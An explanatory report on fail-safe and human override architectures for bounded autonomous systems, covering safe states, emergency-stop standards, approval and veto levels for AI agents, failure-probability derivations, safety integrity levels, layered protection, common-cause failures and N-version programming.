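# Fail-safe and human override architectures for bounded autonomous control systems

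## What bounded autonomy, fail-safe and override mean

Bounded autonomy is independent action by a machine within limits that people set in advance. Examples include an autopilot that holds a course, a driverless taxi that serves one district of a city, and a program that sorts security alerts overnight. Designers must decide what should happen when such a system breaks, meets something it cannot handle, or approaches its limits. Some designs rely on one device, such as a stop button, while others combine monitors, backup controllers, duplicate channels and human operators. The terms used to compare these designs come from aviation, nuclear power, road-vehicle law and, more recently, software security, and the same word can have different meanings in different fields.

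### The kinds of bound

People can limit where a machine operates, which states it may enter and which actions it may take, and they can require somebody's permission for some of those actions. Most real systems combine several of these limits.

Automated cars are the clearest example of autonomy limited by place. European law uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to function. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists geography, environment, time of day and road features among these conditions. The domain is especially narrow for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) normally allows such a car to start or end its automated mode only in a parking space or a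 designated handover area, and limits its speed to 30 km/h.

The speed cap is a limit on state, meaning the vehicle's condition regardless of its location. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a wingman flying in formation that must never come within 30 metres of the lead aircraft. A wingman at 31 metres is still outside that limit but may already be closing too fast to turn away. The paper also describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. A workable limit on state must therefore be stricter than the limit people care about, by a margin that depends on how well the machine can brake or turn.

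The automatic shutdown system in a nuclear plant, called the scram system, is an example of a limit on action. It stops the chain reaction without waiting for an operator when the readings require it, but it cannot do anything else, such as raise the power or restart the reactor.

Permissions are an important way to bound the autonomy of AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent may be free to write code and run tests but need a person's approval before it merges a change to the login system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, covers which actions need explicit approval, whether one approval extends to all the actions that follow, and whether the user can withdraw it. An approval that covers all later actions and that nobody can withdraw barely limits the agent.

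### Schraagen's case that all machine autonomy is bounded

In *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen argues that all machine autonomy is bounded. He borrows the idea from Herbert Simon, who held that people reason rationally only within a simplified model of the world, because their memory and attention cannot cope with all of it. Under the strict definition that the chapter treats as an ideal, an autonomous system would keep itself functioning in its environment, perform without help and set its own goals. Current systems do not meet that standard outside known and static surroundings, so any autonomy they have is relative to a simplified model of their task.

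The chapter's cases are weapons. Phalanx and Goalkeeper are systems from the 1970s that defend ships at close range. Once a person switches them on, they find, track and engage incoming threats without AI or further human input. Operators set the approach angles and speeds that count as a threat. Schraagen calls what the machine does after activation "platform autonomy" and the human decision about the task and its constraints "mission autonomy". Mission autonomy sets the boundary within which the platform acts. On this view, safety work should concentrate on enforcing those constraints.

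Eggert, another contributor to the same book, objects that human control before activation does not make it unnecessary afterwards. Schraagen accepts this, but replies that most systems let a person intervene and that a machine that departs from its programmed constraints cannot have been properly tested. The point about testing is a weak one for fail-safes, because a fail-safe exists for the conditions that testing missed, and Schraagen concedes in the same chapter that surprise is always present.

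The word "bounded" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a machine's ability or to its permission to act. Schraagen's general description concerns ability, since a machine can cope with far less variety than the world contains. The mission constraints concern permission. For example, a car that cannot see in fog has limited ability, and people may set a rule that keeps it parked in fog. Engineers who speak of bounded autonomy usually mean the rule. The danger arises when a machine has permission to operate in conditions it cannot handle.

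### Safe states, and why an aircraft cannot simply stop

A safe state is a condition the system can stay in without causing harm. A design is fail-safe if a failure puts the system into a safe state. It is fail-operational if the system keeps working after a failure, perhaps with reduced function. The choice between them depends mostly on whether the system can reach a safe state when it loses power.

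Stopping a factory press is usually safe. Springs can apply the brake while air pressure holds it off, so the press stops if a hose bursts, a cable is cut or someone presses the stop button. Designers still have to keep a raised ram from falling, but once they have done that, the press can safely stay stopped for a week.

An aircraft in flight, by contrast, has safe states, such as level flight at a sufficient height, that last only while something keeps controlling it. Switching off the flight controls also removes the means of reaching a runway. Its essential controls therefore have to be fail-operational, at least until it lands.

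A nuclear reactor falls between the two because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, as radioactive fission products decay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Full-Text Glossary* uses the term "cold shutdown" only for a later condition, when the coolant is at atmospheric pressure and below 200 degrees Fahrenheit (93 degrees Celsius). So a fail-safe can stop the chain reaction, but cooling must continue for some time afterward.

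Road vehicles look more like the press, since a car can always brake. The European Commission defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that minimises risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition, and calls the resulting stable, stopped state the minimal risk condition. A vehicle that cannot continue its trip might brake to a halt in its lane or pull over. Whether the end state is safe depends on where the car stops, and some driverless cars have halted in live traffic.

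The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found the term ambiguous on this point. It can mean the condition a vehicle can attain given the limits of its driving system, or the condition one should expect of it given only the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. Suppose a car has lost some of its sensors and can do no better than stop in its lane, although the hard shoulder is empty. Stopping in the lane is the attainable condition, and stopping on the shoulder is the expected one. SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the attainable reading, but people inside and outside the standard often mean the other. The attainable reading is more lenient because it requires less of a less capable driving system.

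*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the levels of driving automation to business computer systems and replaces the minimal risk condition with rollback to a stable state. Rollback works for a changed file or a blocked account, but not for a payment that has left the bank or an email that somebody has read. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI in software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion for letting a machine act alone, because an error that people can undo is only a setback. Ghanem adds that machines acting on the physical world often cannot undo their actions.

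### Override in three directions

An override is an action by which a person or a separate machine replaces, limits or halts the commands of the controller in charge.

The most familiar kind of override is a person overriding a machine, and its simplest form is the emergency stop. A person can have the power to override a vehicle without having the power to drive it. Under the European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, an on-board operator may request a minimal risk manoeuvre, and a remote operator may do the same where it is safe, but neither may drive the vehicle. The driving system continues to steer and brake throughout.

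Machines also override people. When the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter detects an imminent crash, it takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. One machine can override another, too. For example, a simple monitor can check a complex controller's commands and switch to a simpler backup controller if those commands would lead to danger.

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's commands during operation and replacing or altering those that would make the system unsafe. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the mechanism does not depend on whether the commands come from a human pilot, a conventional autopilot or a neural network. The safety filter passes commands through unchanged unless it has to intervene. Engineers can verify a small filter more easily than a large controller, and they need not repeat the verification each time the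 controller changes.

The same mathematics may apply whether an override involves a person or only software, but the two cases differ in operation. A pilot can be surprised by an intervention and fight it, which software will not do unless programmed to. People also need time to notice a problem before they can override anything. Since a single aircraft or plant may contain overrides in all three directions, its designers have to decide which override takes priority when two conflict.

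### Approval before an action, and supervision with a veto

Discussions of "oversight" tend to conflate two forms of human control over a machine's individual actions. In the first, approval, often called "human in the loop", the machine prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it. In the second, supervision with a veto, or "human on the loop", the machine acts within preset limits while a person watches and can stop it.

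Approval and supervision differ most when the person does nothing. If the person is asleep, overloaded or cut off, an action that needs approval does not happen, while one that is only supervised goes ahead. Approval is the safer default where waiting is harmless, as with a proposed change to a database. Where waiting is dangerous, as when an aircraft is descending towards a hillside, a machine that needs approval before it acts may do more harm than good.

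Ghanem's scale of five autonomy levels, published in July 2026, is built around this distinction.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | May supply information | Perform the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
| L2, approved autonomy | Prepares each action and carries it out after approval | Approve each action |
| L3, bounded autonomy | Acts within a pre-authorised range of reversible actions with limited consequences | Set the range, can veto or halt in real time, audit a sample afterwards |
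| L4, full autonomy | Acts | Learn of it afterwards, or not at all |

Each action has its own level, so one system may work at several. In Ghanem's examples, merging generated code that touches logins or encryption belongs at L2. Blocking a suspicious source of network traffic can run at L3 if the block expires automatically, and removing duplicate security alerts can run at L4. Besides reversibility, the choice of level depends on how bad an error would be, whether a competent person has time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the machine's inputs. Ghanem uses "bounded autonomy" only for L3, although the conditions on L4 mean it is also bounded in the ordinary sense.

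Ghanem argues for the framework but reports no experiment. One of its central claims is offered as a hypothesis to test, namely that when the volume of actions is high, auditing a sample at L3 catches more errors than approving every action at L2. Software developers seem to prefer approval. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classified 1,535 survey responses by the most autonomy a developer would accept for a task. The median response was that AI output should take effect only after explicit approval, while 10% of responses accepted action with an optional veto and 16% accepted full automation.

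Level numbers are not comparable across scales. Approval of each action is L2 for Ghanem, L3 in the developer survey and A2 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), whose top level, A4, is for agents that can pass limited authority to other agents. In the scale used by *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the user as "approver" hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, which is close to the opposite of approving each action.

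### Two kinds of error, and one layer or several

A protective device can fail to act when needed or act when it should not. Engineers express the first error as a probability of failure on demand. A value of 0.01 means the device fails to respond to one real emergency in a hundred, on average. The NRC counts a reactor disturbance in which the scram system fails among the "worst case" accidents that drive its regulation.

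The second error is spurious activation, known in aviation as nuisance activation. This is a stop or override when there is no danger, so it can happen during normal operation. Both errors can occur without a broken part, and the European Commission lists false and missed detections among the hazards that can arise in a driving system without any fault.

Making a trigger more sensitive tends to reduce missed activations but increase spurious ones. The European Commission's valet-parking rules address a small instance of this trade-off. A car that has suffered recognised damage must go directly to its minimal risk condition, but one that only seems to have left its permitted area because of a brief positioning error may continue once its position is confirmed. The consequences of a spurious activation again depend on the safe state. Stopping a press unnecessarily loses some production, while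 an unwanted command in an aircraft close to the ground can itself create an emergency.

A single-point design relies on one device or sensor for protection, so if that fails, no protection remains. It is cheap, easy to test and easy to understand. A layered design uses several barriers, each meant to work when the others have failed. The nuclear industry calls this defence in depth, which the NRC describes as multiple independent and redundant layers, arranged so that safety never relies exclusively on any one of them. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) report in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that the nuclear field has not always used or defined the term consistently.

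Much of the value of layering depends on the layers being independent. The *Glossary of terms* from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines common-cause failure as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components due to a single event or cause. The cause could be a flood, the loss of a shared power supply, or the same mistake in two copies of a program. Two monitors drawn as separate layers have a single point of failure if they read the same sensor, because a plausible but wrong value can defeat both. Layers also bring their own false alarms, so where any one layer can stop the machine, each added layer is another source of unnecessary stops.

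## A single device that stops the system

The simplest protection for a machine is a device that stops it, and most such devices have three parts. The first is a sensor that detects danger or a button that a person presses. The second is a logic unit, which may be one relay or a small dedicated computer, that determines whether to stop the machine. The third is an actuator, such as a switch or a valve, that cuts the power or shuts off the supply. The parts work in series, so the device fails if any part does.

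### De-energise-to-trip wiring

One example is a system that keeps the pressure in a vessel below a limit. The logic unit normally sends a current through a solenoid valve, a small valve operated by a magnet. This lets compressed air through to the main inlet valve, where it holds the valve open against a spring. When the pressure reading gets too high, the logic unit cuts the current. The solenoid valve then vents the air, and the spring closes the inlet valve, stopping flow into the vessel. Engineers call this arrangement de-energise-to-trip, where a trip is a protective shutdown.

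A loss of power or air has the same effect as a command to stop, as it does with the spring-applied brake on a factory press. The sensor can work on the same principle. Many industrial sensors signal with a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, so a broken wire gives a reading of zero, which no real pressure could produce. The logic unit can stop the system when it gets that reading.

Cutting the current does not move the valve if its stem has corroded in place or its spring has snapped. The valve also stays where it is if welded relay contacts or a short circuit from another supply keep current flowing to the coil. If the sensor is stuck at a normal reading, the logic unit never cuts the current.

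De-energise-to-trip wiring also causes spurious stops, because any loose connection can halt the plant. Designers sometimes choose the opposite, energise-to-trip, where an unwanted activation would do harm. One example is a system that floods a room with fire-extinguishing gas, since a blown fuse should not release the gas on the people inside. An energise-to-trip system needs working power and wiring during the emergency, so it usually has batteries and a circuit that continuously checks the wiring.

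### Dead man's switches, watchdog timers and emergency stops

A dead man's switch lets a machine run only while a person keeps activating it. The classic example is a pedal that a train driver must hold down. Factory robots have a more refined version called an enabling device, which a worker holds while programming the robot from close by. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a three-position type that a US robot standard requires. The robot can move only while the worker holds the device in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it.

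These switches detect a released handle or pedal, which is only a rough sign of lost attention. A driver can fall asleep with a foot on the pedal or wedge the pedal down with a toolbox. Railways have therefore added vigilance devices, which apply the brakes unless the driver responds to periodic prompts.

A watchdog timer applies the same idea to software. The timer counts down, and the control program must reset it before it reaches zero. If the program crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the resets stop and the timer restarts the computer or cuts the power. But a program that keeps running and computes the wrong steering angle will still reset the timer on schedule. Even a partial crash can go undetected if the routine that resets the timer keeps running after the control routine has stopped. Programmers reduce that risk by allowing a reset only after each essential task has reported that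 it finished.

An emergency stop depends on somebody seeing the danger and reaching the button in time. That person can notice faults that no sensor was designed to detect, but the button offers no protection when nobody is there to press it.

| Mechanism | Faults that lead to a stop | Faults that do not |
|---|---|---|
| De-energise-to-trip wiring | Lost power, cut cable, burst air hose, burnt-out coil | Jammed valve, broken spring, welded contacts, sensor stuck at a normal value |
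| Dead man's switch | Operator lets go, falls or leaves | Operator is inattentive but still holding on; someone has tied the switch down |
| Watchdog timer | Program crashes, hangs or runs too slowly | Program runs on time but gives wrong commands |
| Emergency stop | Anything a person notices in time | Anything nobody notices, or that happens faster than a person can react |

The last three mechanisms only send the stop signal. Each still needs an actuator, so a welded contact or a jammed valve can make any of them fail.

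### What the standards require of a stop

The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out the main rules for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. The stop must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Once activated, it stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

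ISO also requires that people be able to decide to press the button without thinking through the consequences. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller has no time to consider whether stopping will drop a load somewhere else. Designers have to address such effects beforehand, which on some machines means keeping magnetic clamps or brakes powered after everything else has stopped. The standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. This exclusion matters for vehicles because stopping in the wrong place can create a new hazard.

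ISO also treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and other safety functions, never as a substitute for them. OSHA similarly advises that, for robots, such complementary measures should not be the main way of reducing a risk that is initially medium or higher. A machine that relies on its emergency stop alone would therefore fall short of both, even if the stop worked perfectly.

How the machine comes to rest is the subject of another standard, IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016) covers the electrical equipment of machines that are not portable by hand while working, and it sorts stop functions into categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a maker of robot arms, summarises them:

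- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The US standard NFPA 79 also classifies stops this way. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes its category 0 as an uncontrolled stop, because the drives cannot steer or brake the motion without power. A heavy flywheel may coast for some time. A category 1 stop uses the motors as brakes before removing power. In the IRC5 robot controller, according to the manual section *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the servo motors stop the robot and the controller removes power after about one second. This delay is useful if the motors work, but if they have failed, a runaway arm moving at 250 mm per second, which OSHA gives as the speed limit for a robot in manual mode,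 could travel another 25 cm before the power is removed.

IEC 60204-1, as reproduced in JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 leaves the power on, which suits a pause in production when the robot should hold its position and resume quickly, but a control fault could set it moving again.

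Cutting the power does not remove all the energy from a machine. OSHA warns that capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders can store hazardous energy, and that an arm may drop on a worker when a leaking hydraulic line loses pressure. The safe state for such a machine has to include something that holds the arm up, such as a spring-applied brake.

### Deriving the probability of failure on demand

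Some faults in a stopping device are obvious at once, such as a cut cable that halts the plant. Lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) call a fault dangerous if it leaves the device unable to do its job, and also classify faults by whether automatic diagnostics can detect them. Faults that are both dangerous and undetected are the troublesome ones, because a valve that normally stays open looks the same seized as healthy until somebody tests it or an emergency occurs.

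The standard formula for the effect of these hidden faults is short enough to derive here. Suppose they arise at a constant rate of L per hour and technicians test the device every T hours, repairing whatever they find so that it is as good as new. The probability that the device has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−Lt). When Lt is small, this is very nearly Lt. The probability therefore climbs in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to LT just before the next. An emergency may come at any point in the interval, so the figure that matters is the average height of that line:

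average probability of failure on demand ≈ (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ Lt dt = LT/2

For a device with L = 2 in a million per hour and a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and LT is 0.0175. Half of that is about 0.0088, so the device would fail in about one in 114 emergencies. The exact integral gives 0.0087, so the approximation slightly overestimates the chance of failure.

Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the same number is also the average fraction of time the device is out of action. Here that comes to about 77 hours a year, so no real device meets ISO's requirement of availability at all times. This average combines many years in which nothing goes wrong with a few in which the device doesn't work for months. When a yearly test finds a hidden fault, the device has been out of action for about six months on average.

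Such discoveries are rare. For the same rate and test interval, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that about 56 years would pass before the first hidden failure, while a site with 25 such devices could expect one about every second year. Tests at a plant with one valve therefore provide very little information about the valve's failure rate. A valve that failed ten times as often, at 20 failures in a million hours, would still have about a 17% chance of passing ten yearly tests in a row. Engineers have to take their values of L from data pooled across many sites.

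The formula can also be used to estimate how often accidents will happen. If the pressure in the vessel rises out of control once in ten years, the device reduces accidents from one in ten years to about one in 1,100 years. The estimate holds only if emergencies are rare and the cause of the emergency does not also disable the device. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the measure for devices that are needed less than once a year. For a light barrier that stops a press several times a day, engineers instead use the probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

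### Safety integrity levels and the test interval

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table takes the bands from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group. The last column uses LT/2 to show how often technicians would have to test the example device to reach each band.

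| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Test interval when L is 2 in a million per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 14 months to 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 6 weeks to 14 months |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 4 days to 6 weeks |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10 hours to 4 days |

At 0.0088, the example device is near the weak end of SIL 2. Testing it every six months halves the probability to 0.0044, which is still SIL 2. Reaching SIL 3 would require a test at least every six weeks, and each test interrupts production or leaves the plant unprotected for a while. If a yearly test slips by two months, the device drops to SIL 1.

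The bands apply to the combined failure probability of the whole chain, from sensor to actuator. The 61508 Association lists typical dangerous undetected failure rates of 2.1 per million hours for a shut-off valve with its solenoid, 0.5 for a pressure transmitter and about 0.02 for the three logic modules together. A single chain of these parts, tested yearly, has a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0115, just outside SIL 2. The valve accounts for 80% of that figure and the logic for less than 1%, so exercising the valve more often would reduce the probability far more than a better computer would.

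Repair time can add to a device's probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve down a subsea well, which takes a month to repair because the work requires hiring a rig. If the well keeps producing during the repair, the repair time adds 0.0058 to that probability, on top of about 0.0175 from hidden failures. It adds nothing if the operator shuts the well until the repair is complete.

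### What failure records show

LT/2 assumes that each test finds every hidden fault, but real tests miss some. The 61508 Association compares a typical test of an emergency shutdown valve with the failure modes recorded in OREDA, a database of equipment failures in the oil and gas industry. Failure to close makes up 32% of the recorded failures, structural defects 24%, internal leakage 15%, slow operation 11% and other causes 18%. Closing the valve, timing it and inspecting it should reveal everything except internal leakage, so the test covers 85% of failures. This figure is somewhat generous, because it assumes that a visual inspection would catch every failure in the "other" category.

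The remaining 15% stay hidden until someone overhauls or replaces the valve. If the example device is overhauled every ten years, its average probability of failure rises from 0.0088 to about 0.021, which is SIL 1. Testing every six months instead of every year then lowers the figure only to about 0.017, a reduction of 18%, whereas it would halve the figure if tests found every failure. Duplicating parts does not remove the problem. In The 61508 Association's example, with three transmitters and two valves, allowing for incomplete tests raised the estimate from 0.0014 to 0.0034.

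Some failures go undetected in every functional test and appear only in a real emergency. Lundteigen separates these from the hidden failures counted in the IEC 61508 formula. For example, a valve might close smoothly during a test at low flow but stick against the full flow from a ruptured pipe. Calculated figures are therefore best read as what a well-maintained device can achieve.

Maintenance records suggest that many devices do worse. Data collected by Havtil (2026), Norway's offshore safety regulator, show that how well safety barriers worked when called on differed widely between installations in 2025. According to Havtil, results have been improving for several barriers that used to fall short of the industry's own requirements, possibly because companies now test more carefully. But the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in a year, and safety-critical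 work was behind schedule on several of them. The backlog covers far more than shutdown valves, so it cannot be converted into a failure probability. Where the late work includes tests of such valves, however, T is longer than the safety calculation assumed.

The spurious trip rate measures how often spurious stops occur, and NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics* covers it alongside the two failure probabilities. The 61508 Association lists 3.9 safe failures per million hours for the valve and solenoid together, or one in about 29 years. A site with 25 such assemblies would have one roughly every 14 months. This is a rough upper estimate of spurious stops caused by the hardware, since not every safe failure stops the plant, and it leaves out false readings and human error.

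The same data show how much de-energise-to-trip design helps. About 73% of solenoid failures are safe, compared with 53% for the main valve and its actuator. This difference is consistent with how the parts work, since a failed coil releases the air, whereas a large valve can seize in any position.

### The case for one simple device, and the case against

Engineers can test a simple device completely. A relay circuit with three on-off inputs has eight possible input combinations, and a technician can try them all in a few minutes. A program that reads one 64-bit number has so many possible inputs that testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Engineers can use mathematical proof and careful design to gain confidence in such software, but they cannot test every input.

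A single device also involves few interactions. A hard-wired stop that cuts power downstream of the main controller will work whatever the controller is doing, and a software update to the controller cannot alter it. The SIL arithmetic above does not include this benefit because it counts random hardware failures and leaves out design mistakes. Two devices with the same calculated probability of failure may differ greatly in how likely they are to contain an unforeseen design error.

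The main weakness of relying on one ordinary valve is that, with yearly tests, it will fail in about one emergency in a hundred. That may be acceptable for a machine that can injure one person and seldom goes wrong. In a plant that could kill many people, the same valve would need a test every few weeks, and the tests would have to find nearly every fault. Adding a second valve is usually more practical.

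A device's simplicity does not protect it when its only sensor gives a wrong but plausible value, as happened with the single angle-of-attack sensor that fed an automatic trim system on the Boeing 737 MAX. With one sensor, the designer also has only one threshold for balancing missed emergencies against spurious stops. People who lose production to spurious stops may be tempted to bypass the device, and a bypassed device has a probability of failure on demand of 1. OSHA tells its inspectors to check that nobody has disabled or removed a robot's safeguards.

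## How much a second and third layer add

When one valve doesn't give enough protection, a plant usually adds barriers. The pressure vessel described above might have an alarm that prompts an operator to act, an automatic shut-off, and a relief valve that opens mechanically when the pressure gets too high. The benefit depends largely on how often these barriers fail together, which is much harder to measure than how often each fails alone.

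### Layer of protection analysis

The process industries estimate the combined effect of several layers with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) says the method spread after its Center for Chemical Process Safety published a book on it in 2001. An analyst picks one initiating event, such as a failed pressure controller, and one harmful outcome, such as a burst vessel, and lists the barriers between them. The accident happens only if every barrier fails, so the analyst multiplies the event's yearly frequency by each barrier's probability of failure on demand.

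Suppose the pressure rises out of control once in ten years, the operator fails to deal with one alarm in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred. These are round numbers for illustration. The shut-off has the probability of 0.0088 derived earlier, so:

accident frequency = 0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.0088 × 0.01 = 0.00000088 per year

That is about one accident in 1.1 million years. AIChE's *LOPA* describes the inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates, so an analyst would round this to one in a million years.

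No plant runs long enough to check such a figure against experience. It depends on the assumption that the barriers fail independently, meaning that one barrier's failure doesn't change the others' chances of failing. *Layers of Protection Analysis*, by the consultancy Primatech, gives this as the condition for multiplying the numbers. The barriers must also be independent of the initiating event. If the pressure rose because the plant's control computer crashed, an alarm from that computer does not count as a barrier.

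A small overlap between barriers can make an accident much more likely. The example shut-off has two hidden failures per million hours. Suppose its pressure transmitter accounts for 0.5 of these per million hours, the typical rate that The 61508 Association lists, and the operator's alarm reads the same transmitter. With yearly tests, the transmitter is out of action 0.0022 of the time, disabling both barriers. Adding the cases in which they fail separately gives 0.0022 + 0.1 × 0.0066, or about 0.0029, compared with 0.00088 from multiplication. The accident frequency rises to one in about 350,000 years.

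### The beta factor

The same problem arises when designers duplicate a device. For example, a system might have two channels, each a complete chain of sensor, logic unit and valve, with the valves in series so that either can stop the flow. Each channel has LT = 0.0175, as before, and technicians test both on the same day.

If the channels are independent, the probability that both have failed by time t after a test is about Lt × Lt. Averaging over the interval between tests gives:

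(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (Lt)² dt = (LT)²/3 = 0.0175²/3 ≈ 0.0001

One channel alone fails on 0.00875 of demands, so the second channel improves protection about 86-fold.

Squaring the single-channel average would give 0.00008, which is too low for the pair. NTNU explains that testing the channels at the same time makes them dependent, because both are most likely to have failed towards the end of the test interval. Testing them half an interval apart cuts the pair's average by 38% if the channels fail independently.

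The beta factor, written β, is the share of a channel's hidden failures that also disable the other channel. It splits the failure rate L into a shared part, βL, and a separate part, (1 − β)L. The shared part behaves like a single device, and the separate part like an independent pair. With β at 5%:

- Shared failures: β × LT/2 = 0.05 × 0.00875 ≈ 0.00044
- Separate failures: ((1 − β) × LT)²/3 = (0.95 × 0.0175)²/3 ≈ 0.00009
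- Total: about 0.00053

Counting shared failures reduces the improvement over one channel from 86-fold to about 16-fold. Shared failures make up over 80% of the remaining failures, so installing more reliable channels of the same kind would help less than finding out what the channels have in common.

In this model, adding channels can improve protection by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here. A third channel lowers the total only from 0.00053 to 0.00044, whereas three independent channels would lower it to about 0.000001. The model is pessimistic about the third channel because it assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. The PDS method, developed by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, assumes that the third channel survives half the events that disable the other two, which brings the total down to 0.00022.

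Values of β have often come from expert judgement. To get better ones, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They recommended higher values than a 2013 handbook had used: 12% instead of 5% for shutdown valves, 15% instead of 6% for process transmitters, and 20% instead of 5% for fire dampers. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause events for certain equipment.

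With β at 12%, the two-channel example fails on 0.0011 of demands. The second channel improves protection by a factor of less than eight, and the pair drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2. Changing β within the range seen in the field therefore affects this result more than most refinements to the rest of the calculation.

### Voting between channels

The pair above uses one-out-of-two voting, in which either channel can stop the plant. This reduces missed stops but nearly doubles spurious ones, because a false signal from either channel is enough to cause a stop. Two-out-of-two voting requires both channels to agree, so it reduces spurious stops but increases missed ones.

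Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise that keeps one false signal from stopping the plant and one dead channel from preventing a stop. It misses a real emergency if any two channels have failed, and there are three such pairs. If the channels fail independently, each pair contributes (LT)²/3 to the probability of a miss, for a total of (LT)², or about 0.0003.

The table compares the arrangements, assuming that each channel gives a false signal once in ten years and that technicians correct it quickly. The last two columns use a β of 5% for both kinds of error and apply the PDS correction for three channels.

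| Arrangement | Missed stops per demand, independent channels | Missed stops per demand, β = 5% | Spurious stops, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | One in 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | One in 5 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.0175 | 0.0171 | One in 200 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | One in 100 years |

The PDS correction doubles β for two-out-of-three voting, because a cause that disables only two of the three channels still prevents the system from stopping the plant. So this arrangement misses about twice as many emergencies as one-out-of-two but causes about one-twentieth as many spurious stops. One-out-of-two is the better choice where a spurious stop is cheap and harmless, while two-out-of-three is more attractive when restarting the plant is hazardous or when frequent spurious stops might lead staff to bypass the protection.

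Voting protects only against failures in replicated parts. Plants often install three sensors but only one shut-off valve. In the chain described earlier, the valve accounted for 80% of missed stops, so voting among sensors would mainly reduce spurious stops.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment on independent programs

Copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. N-version programming is meant to avoid this. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them in parallel and uses the majority output. The strongest claims about its reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

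*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared every output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

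Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number is about 100 standard deviations higher, far more than chance could explain.

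About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from the two universities shared some faults. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Several programmers checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. The specification was clear about this, so the programmers had independently found the same part of the problem difficult.

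Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several former students argued that the experiment's programming process was casual and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the rival study had tested for independence. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the critics' own and also rejected independence. The reply is one side's account of a bitter argument, but the NASA result is strong evidence against the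 claim that poor method explained Knight and Leveson's finding.

Voting reduced failures in the experiment. According to the reply, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, a 15- to 20-fold improvement. Based on the published failure counts, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001, a more than 600-fold improvement, if the programs had failed independently. As with the duplicated valves, the benefit was large but far smaller than multiplying the individual failure rates would predict. Knight and Leveson still advised against relying on the technique where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

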